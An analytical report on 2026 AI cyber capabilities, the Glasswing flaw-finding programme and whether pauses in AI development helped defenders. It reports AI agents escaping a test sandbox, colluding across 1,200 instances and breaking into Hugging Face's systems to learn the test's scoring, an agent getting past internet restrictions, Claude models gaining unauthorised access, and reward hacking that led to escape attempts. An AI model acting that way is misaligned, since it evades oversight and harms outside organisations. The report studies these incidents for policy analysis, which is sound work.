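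In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. But the newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

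The simulated networks were small and had no staff defending them, and the attacker started with access to the network. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but in a real company the first failed attempt might alert someone who then shuts the attacker out. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack weakly defended systems, and leaves open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

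AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI cannot say whether a faster trend has begun. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them, so the tests are now too easy to show how far the models have advanced.

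### How many flaws defenders found and repaired

After about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic was also scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects, where Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible flaws that it rated serious. Human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and judged about 91 per cent to be real and 62 per cent to be both real and serious.

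Repair was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only finished patches.

Later counts also show far more discoveries than repairs. They come from different sources and cannot be added together.

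| Count | Flaws found | Repairs | Main weakness of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers by 22 May | 530 | 75 | Many reports were recent, and some repairs went unrecorded |
| Survey of partners for April to July, plus Anthropic's own scanning to October | About 135,000 | More than 9,300 | Fewer than half of the surveyed partners gave repair figures |
| Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November | 37,966 | 217 | The ledger includes duplicates and probably misses repairs |

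The survey figures come from CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, which adds that only 33 organisations supplied data. Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws found is at least five times higher.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger between September and November but recorded only 15 more repairs. VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, calls the overall result a staggering failure.

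That judgement is too harsh. VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed, so the ledger is probably incomplete. Some of the delay also comes before maintainers hear about a flaw. By May, reviewers had checked just over a quarter of the open-source flaws the model had rated serious.

When reports are sent unchecked, the maintainers have to check them. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanning service. They accepted six as minor flaws and had not yet assessed the other nine. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. He also disputed the claim that Mythos finds flaws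 better than other models.

Companies that repair their own code can move much faster than open-source projects. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to organisation, since open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who must first receive and assess a confidential report. A finished patch still protects only the people who install it.

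### How long the head start lasted

By one measure, the head start lasted just over three weeks. On 30 April, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that AISI had judged GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. Software maintainers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public, so many would still have been working on the first reports.

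This comparison of finding flaws understates Anthropic's lead in developing exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to break into a system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, while GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. The difference suggests a lead of four or five months, though the margins of error are wide. Some earlier comparisons had used a weaker version of Mythos Preview.

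GPT-5.5 is also a closed model, so OpenAI can block requests and close accounts. Defenders therefore had a head start of more than three weeks over people who need a copy that OpenAI can't control, but nobody has measured its length for these skills. In June, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

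OpenAI restricted access differently. On 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber danger in its safety framework. Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Two days later, OpenAI started releasing the model more widely in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It plans to give defenders more access through a programme called Daybreak.

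Anthropic initially withheld all of Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI withheld only some of Astra's abilities. By the time OpenAI did so, Anthropic was using the narrower method too. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Fable 5 made the company's newer Mythos model broadly available but blocked cyber work that could serve attack as well as defence. The narrower method lets the public use the model for other purposes, but it depends on safeguards that can recognise dangerous requests.

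By November, the expected wave of attacks had not appeared in the public record. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic. Todd reports that they had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws discovered by AI in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for flaws in general.

The head start may have helped, but we cannot tell how much from these figures. They cover only disclosed flaws, which defenders have often already repaired, and leave out those that attackers have found and kept secret. Attackers may also have had little need for new flaws while so many organisations left old ones unrepaired.

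### Whether defenders need more capable models

If defenders can find important flaws only with the newest model, delaying that model leaves those flaws unfixed. Mozilla's experience supports this argument. Using Mythos Preview, it found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Epoch AI also found that the number of serious flaws 21 notable organisations recorded in May was 262 per cent above the 2025 level.

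But those organisations were also searching much harder, partly with Anthropic's money. Nobody has published a test in which defenders spent the same amount on Mythos Preview and an older model, so it is unclear how many of the flaws an older model would have missed. The developers of curl had already checked their code with several AI tools when they first tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The start-up AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to advertise Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program.

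Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in developing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws is less certain. This weakens the case for speeding up AI development to help defenders, because attackers need exploits more than defenders do. Defenders still benefit indirectly, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and helps to show how serious it is. With so many reports waiting for review, this could save them valuable time on false alarms.

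Defenders needed Mythos Preview partly because of the race between AI developers. Anthropic gave it to them because it expected others to build similar models soon. If every developer had stopped at Opus 4.6, both defenders and attackers would have had weaker tools. Defenders could have kept searching for flaws with Opus 4.6, which many had barely used for that. The loss of Mythos Preview would have been serious mainly if skilled human attackers, such as those working for governments, were already finding flaws that Opus 4.6 missed.

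### Whether a slower pace helps repair

Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now limit progress in software security more than finding them does. Whether slower AI development would let repairs catch up depends on which models it delays.

Suppose a new model can find 240 flaws in a program, the maintainers can repair 20 a month, and attackers get an equally good model five months after the defenders. The maintainers will have repaired 100 flaws by then, and attackers can look for the other 140.

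| Change | Head start | Repairs per month | Flaws left when attackers get the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 20 | 140 |
| Everyone gets the model a year later | 5 months | 20 | 140 |
| Only attackers get it later, by 5 months | 10 months | 20 | 40 |
| Maintainers work twice as fast | 5 months | 40 | 40 |

Delaying the model for everybody does not help with these repairs, because maintainers cannot fix flaws they have not found. It helps only with work that does not need the model, though there is plenty of that, such as making backups, separating hospital equipment from the internet and clearing backlogs of known flaws. But a slowdown protects software best if it begins after defenders have a model and before attackers do. Keeping weights secure and delaying open-weight releases would have that effect, and so would a general pause in training, as long as defenders could keep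 using the models they already had.

In this example, doubling the speed of repair helps exactly as much as doubling the head start. AI can also help speed up repairs. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches, and in August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits to projects that include repairing open-source software and automating that work. A person still has to check that a patch does not break anything. More capable models may gradually take over some of this checking, in which case slowing AI development would also delay repairs.

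The maintainers who asked for fewer reports needed Anthropic to send them at a pace they could handle, not to stop training models. Anthropic now agrees a rate with a project before sending it a large batch. However, a known flaw remains just as dangerous while its report waits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw. VulnCheck's count of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, which suggests that such rediscovery is already common.

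Maintainers will therefore have a third of the time they had before, largely because AI has improved. If slower progress in the models available to attackers made rediscovery less likely, longer deadlines would be safe again. The shorter deadline is probably the best evidence from 2026 that rapid AI development can hurt defenders.

Anthropic has also found ways to help defenders without giving them full access to the model. Since August, its business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code for flaws and suggest repairs, but they cannot use the scan to request an exploit. In October, Anthropic created three levels of access for professionals who need more. In Anthropic's tests of simulated attacks, reported by Todd, safeguards at the basic defensive level blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Those at the level for authorised attack testing blocked none, and the model completed 34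 of 50. An account with that level of access would be very useful to a thief, so security is still needed even when users are vetted.

### Old machines and human bodies

A head start of a few weeks or months is useful for a browser because its maker can send a patch to almost every user over the internet. But the old industrial systems that worry Hendrycks and colleagues may go unrepaired for years. To allow for this, Anthropic will agree to longer timetables than its new deadlines set for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

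The pace of AI matters more to such operators than to browser makers. The length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete would grow about 23-fold in three years if it doubled every eight months, and about 200-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. AISI does not offer either trend as a forecast, but a water company that needs three years to replace its control equipment would have to prepare for a much more capable attacker under the faster trend. Until the new equipment is in place, the company can disconnect its most vulnerable machines and practise running the plant by hand.

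Protecting people from a pathogen is slower still, and only partly because it involves more physical work.

| | Well-maintained software | Old industrial systems | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the weakness | Owners can search their own code | Owners may not have the code | Identifying a dangerous virus can itself help attackers |
| Making a remedy | Often days or weeks | May require new equipment | Usually months or years for a vaccine |
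| Delivering it | Automatic download | Engineers visit each site and may have to stop the machinery | Factories make every dose and health workers give it |
| If the remedy is faulty | The maker sends another update | The plant may stop working | Nobody can take back a dose |

The most important difference, in the first row, is that a programmer who finds a flaw before an attacker does can usually remove it. Discovering that a virus could cause a pandemic does not make anyone immune and, as Esvelt fears, may tell an attacker which virus to use. Giving biologists a powerful model early and asking them to find as many dangers as possible, as Anthropic asked its software partners to do, could therefore increase the risk.

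Early access could still help biologists design vaccines and drugs or improve screening software. But a lead of three weeks, or even five months, is short compared with the time needed for trials, manufacturing and changes to buildings.

Biological defence does have two advantages over cyber defence. A good respirator works against a virus that nobody has identified, whereas a software patch normally fixes only a known flaw. Protecting enough people can also stop an outbreak before it reaches everyone else, while a hospital with an unpatched server remains open to a targeted attack however well other hospitals protect themselves.

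## What different kinds of pause do to defenders, and what the pauses of 2026 did

A pause in AI development can change when defenders first get to use a new capability and when anyone can download a model that has it. If defenders get the model as soon as it exists, the time between these two dates is the adaptation buffer. Without a pause, the buffer's length depends mainly on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

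### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January at four months, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The gap on the index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true lag may be longer. According to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, Epoch used a generous definition of catching up. An open model qualified if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of repeated calculations on resampled data, even if it was probably still behind. Developers also keep some of their best closed models private, so a capability may exist well before the release date from which Epoch counts. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. But it cautions that private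 testers often run open models through outside services, which may make those models look worse than they are.

The lag in cyber skills seems similar or slightly longer. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview had completed, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

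The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier.

The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026), is at the upper end of this range. It puts the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. The gap may have started to widen, because closed models improved so much in April, but Epoch and UK AISI use different tests, so the new figure does not prove it. UK AISI had warned that its own figure could not be used to predict whether open models would match the April jump. On a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21 and Mythos Preview 57. In July the two institutes also tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese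 company Moonshot AI. Their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the latest frontier models.

A model that is months behind the best ones can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. An attacker who can see a fix does not need a model good enough to discover the flaw. Older abilities also become cheaper. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro got less far.

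There appears to be no published figure for the lag in biology. Somebody could calculate one from SecureBio's index of biological capabilities, which SecureBio says uses the same method as Epoch's general index. The result would need careful reading, since some newer models in SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* score below older ones from the same family because they refuse more of the questions.

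The difference in safeguards is clearer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models with 542 questions written by specialists. The most cautious closed models refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though it did not check whether the answers were correct. Since users can also remove an open model's refusals, its safeguards will probably delay an attacker very little once the model has a dangerous biological capability.

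### Four cases compared

Suppose the leading developer will have a model with a dangerous capability in month 3, and followers will release an equally capable open-weight model in month 9. The leader gives defenders its model immediately. The table compares having no pause with three kinds of pause. In two of them, either the leader alone or every developer stops training for 12 months, starting now. In the other, training continues, but followers hold back each open-weight model for 12 months after finishing it. The last column shows how long defenders have for work that does not need the new model.

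| What pauses | Defenders get the capability | Anyone can download it | Early access | Time for other preparations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 3 | Month 9 | 6 months | 9 months |
| Only the leader | Month 9 | Month 9 | None | 9 months |
| Everyone | Month 15 | Month 21 | 6 months | 21 months |
| Only open release | Month 3 | Month 21 | 18 months | 21 months |

If only the leader pauses, it will not have the capability until month 15. Defenders get it in month 9, from the same open model as the attackers, so they lose their whole head start while the attackers are not delayed. This happens whenever one leader pauses for at least as long as the followers' lag, estimated at four to seven months for 2026. A shorter pause removes proportionately less of the head start, so two weeks would reduce a six-month head start to five and a half months.

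When everyone pauses for a year, defenders get a head start of the same length, but a year later. The extra year helps them with work that needs no new AI, but not with repairing flaws that can be found only with the new model.

Delaying only open release is best for preventing misuse, because defenders get both the early model and the extra year. But it doesn't slow the leader's training, so it gives no more time to prevent a loss of control. It also requires the followers, many of them in China, to cooperate, and the leader's weights to stay secure.

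The starting date of a general pause matters as much as its length. Suppose everyone stops training in month 4 instead of now. By then the leader has already given defenders its model, and the followers, who still had five months of work left, finish in month 21. Defenders get 18 months of early access, the same as when only open release is delayed. They would still wait a year longer for the leader's next model, as would everyone else.

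### Followers who learn from leaders

The second row of the table assumes that the followers do not need the leader. But they can read its published research, hire its staff, study its products and use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for Z.ai's progress: the company is very good at its work and has been developing this family of models for longer than almost anyone.

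Let d be the number of months by which the leader's 12-month pause slows the followers. The open model then arrives in month 9 + d and the leader's own model in month 15, so defenders have d − 6 months of early access if d is greater than 6. If the followers lose four months, defenders have no early access, but they gain four months for other preparations. If the followers lose nine months, defenders also get three months of early access. If they lose 12 months, the result is the same as if everyone had paused.

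Nobody has measured d. It is probably above zero, because a follower that relies on copying runs out of better models to copy when the leader stops. But it is probably well below 12, because followers can keep learning from models the leader has already released and make some progress on their own.

The example also includes only one leading company. If a second company is a month behind and does not pause, it can give defenders the capability in month 4, so they lose only one month of their head start. A pause by one company sets defenders back most when nobody else has a similar model they are willing to share.

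Two events in the summer of 2026 resembled parts of the example. In June the American government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, and the company withdrew the model worldwide, as SecureBio recounts. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the restrictions, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The restrictions can hardly have caused that release, because a company needs more than a day to prepare one, but they did not delay it either. GLM-5.2 was not as good as the models Anthropic had to restrict. Still, for about two weeks, the restrictions limited people who used Anthropic's models for defence while attackers gained a stronger free model.

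Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai itself delayed an open release. It withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because it warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Stronger controls have limited value in a model that anyone can alter, so the main benefit was probably the extra time for defenders. Two weeks is short compared with a lag of six or seven months, and Moonshot had in any case planned to wait 11 days between releasing Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. But Z.ai accepted that a dangerous capability can be a reason to hold back an open model, and a government that wanted longer delays could build on that.

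### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-known pauses of 2026 followed an attack that no person had ordered. In July, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

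This was a limited failure of control that took the form of a cyberattack. It was not misuse, because nobody intended the harm. A company needs much the same defences against such agents as against criminals.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted there, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can change its own.

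The episode complicates the case for delaying only open release. GLM-5.2 was about a month old at the time, so a year's delay would have kept it from Hugging Face as well as from criminals. Trusted access to a closed model might have replaced it if Hugging Face already had an account and the model's safeguards did not block its work. The episode also suggests that defenders can get useful help from a model well behind the frontier.

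### OpenAI's pauses in August

OpenAI first stopped its frontier models in research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using tools with internet access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company later restored a more limited and secure way to run code, and assessed tasks individually before letting them resume.

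A second danger then led to further delays. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

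On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it was preparing to release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for urgency.

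The pause seems to have delayed some misuse testing. Help Net Security reported that many Astra training and evaluation tasks had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments. But OpenAI gathered more evidence during August and concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the company's Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, a model at this threshold can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Since OpenAI held back the release until it reached this conclusion, the slower testing did not give attackers access to an untested model.

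Defenders outside OpenAI did not yet have Astra, so they lost no tool, but they may have received it later than they otherwise would have. The limited release began on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, so the delay after the warning was at most 27 days. That figure probably overstates the loss, because selected defenders already had Anthropic's Mythos 5, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, reported restrictions on the features that defenders would have wanted most.

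In return, OpenAI got stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions, and fewer staff and programs with permanent access to sensitive systems. These measures make it harder for an agent to escape and for a thief to steal the model.

Astra is also an exception to the claim that fear of misuse makes developers race. Fortune notes that OpenAI had committed in its safety framework to pausing development at the Critical threshold until it could work out further protections. In this case, a capability that criminals could use was a reason to slow down. However, the delay was short and shows little about what OpenAI would do if a pause threatened its market position.

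### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next pause was broader. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had announced a pause on all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (Associated Press, 2026) instead connected the pause with summer incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming training, but made it conditional on confidence in additional safeguards.

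These terms could hurt defenders more than a halt to training alone. Researchers usually have to let a model use tools to test whether it can carry out a cyberattack, and defenders need it to use tools to search a large program for flaws. If the pause lasted for months and covered outside users, defenders would lose a model they already had. If it covered only OpenAI's internal work, they would lose mainly the results of tests. Those results matter less while the models stay inside the company, but they could still warn hospitals and software makers about what other developers' models will soon be able to do.

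At the end of September, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was permitted to do. This was a delay in access, prompted mainly by a control problem.

This pause probably did little harm to defenders. GPT-6 Astra had already begun to reach users, so they were waiting for an improved version rather than the first tool of its kind. A model that acts outside its limits is also a poor choice for a security team. A team that asks it to examine one hospital server does not want it to interfere with life-support machines. In this case, the work needed to make the model controllable would also make it more useful for defence.

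### Anthropic's halt to outside testing

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review transcripts of its own tests. The review began on 23 July, two days after the disclosure, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office to the company. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside tester's environment mistakenly allowed internet access, and that the models were running without cyber safeguards by design.

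Anthropic then paused external cyber evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones. Both had resumed by 31 August. If the pause began no earlier than the review, it lasted less than six weeks. Anthropic also stopped riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of it had resumed by the end of August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could check them or the company had improved its monitoring.

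Here, slowing down did interrupt work against misuse. Before releasing a model, developers use cyber evaluations to find out how much it could help an attacker, and outsiders can notice dangers developers have missed. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) raises a related concern that limiting access to biological models may make it harder for outsiders to see what those models can do.

Outside testers often have very little time. When SecureBio assessed two early versions of GPT-5.5, it had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. OpenAI released the model two weeks later. A five-week halt at the wrong moment would have prevented this assessment unless OpenAI had also delayed the release. But Anthropic's halt applied to cyber evaluations, so it gave no reason to stop biological ones.

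Continuing the tests unchanged would also have been dangerous, because tests meant to help prevent cyberattacks had led to real intrusions. During the halt, Anthropic moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and introduced software that detects an escape attempt, blocks it and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to state clearly what a model may attack and to monitor the model in real time. It also asks them to check first that the task is possible, because agents often look for forbidden routes when there is no permitted one. Testers lost a few weeks, but should be able to test more dangerous models safely afterwards.

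Defenders could keep using released models, because the halt applied to unreleased ones and the new testing rules did not cover customers of safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5. Anthropic was preparing separate rules for the partners who use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

The pause in reinforcement learning may have reduced misuse in a less obvious way. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments, in which a model can earn rewards by cheating, had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments of that kind. In simulations, the model tried to escape and attack other organisations' systems. It was also willing to give advice on making biological weapons if that would satisfy the program grading its answers. None of the publicly available Claude models Anthropic tested behaved as badly in the same cyber simulations.

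This was an extreme experiment, run by the company whose training methods were in question. But it suggests that a model whose training is bad enough to make it evade control may also stop refusing requests that enable misuse. If so, time spent repairing the training helps with both problems. Anthropic had done some of this work before the July disclosures. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them.

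The repairs were not enough. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed such severe misalignment. It also expects the necessary monitoring to become harder as models improve, which is one reason it supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders can verify.

### Staff, money and time in Congress

A pause that does no direct harm to defenders could still take people or money away from them. One apparent example is Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but the July incidents did not cause it. Anthropic says the transfer was part of a security campaign that began in early April, and most of the teams had met their targets by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presented it as a new step after the summer's incidents.

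The campaign mostly took staff from other work. Besides the engineers, some researchers moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Moving researchers away from training may have slowed development slightly, and better security made it harder for criminals to steal a model. The campaign therefore helped with both aims, but it delayed new products.

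They could still compete for particular specialists. Anthropic lists security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy as separate areas in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, and expects many of the roadmap's goals to need large company-wide efforts. Someone good at finding weaknesses in models could work on either safeguards or alignment. The April campaign also took priority over research where necessary, and some of that research may have been on alignment. A company can reduce this conflict by taking staff from product development, as Anthropic did, but only for as long as it can postpone new products.

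There is little sign that the pauses reduced funding for defence. In August, while some of its riskier training was paused, Anthropic offered its $35 million in credits to projects such as repairing open-source software, and by November it and OpenAI had promised money to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. A much longer pause might change this, since a company whose revenue had stopped growing would have less to give away.

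The leading companies also support both causes in public. Their heads signed the June letter on DNA screening, and Anthropic says some of its senior leaders and many of its employees signed a later one calling for greater coordination on the pace of AI. Signing a letter takes little effort, so how much the companies lobby for each cause would be better evidence.

Competition for time in Congress is easier to imagine. In its spring survey, NTI called the DNA screening bill from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar the most significant policy development of the period. By August, lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. In November, NTI was still asking Congress to pass a screening law.

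The newer proposal may have drawn attention away from DNA screening after the summer, but it cannot explain why the screening bill had already waited about six months. Concern about runaway agents also did not stop the White House from issuing its own screening policy on 5 November, less than two months after OpenAI's second pause. That policy was late, but it had missed its deadline in 2025, long before any of the pauses.
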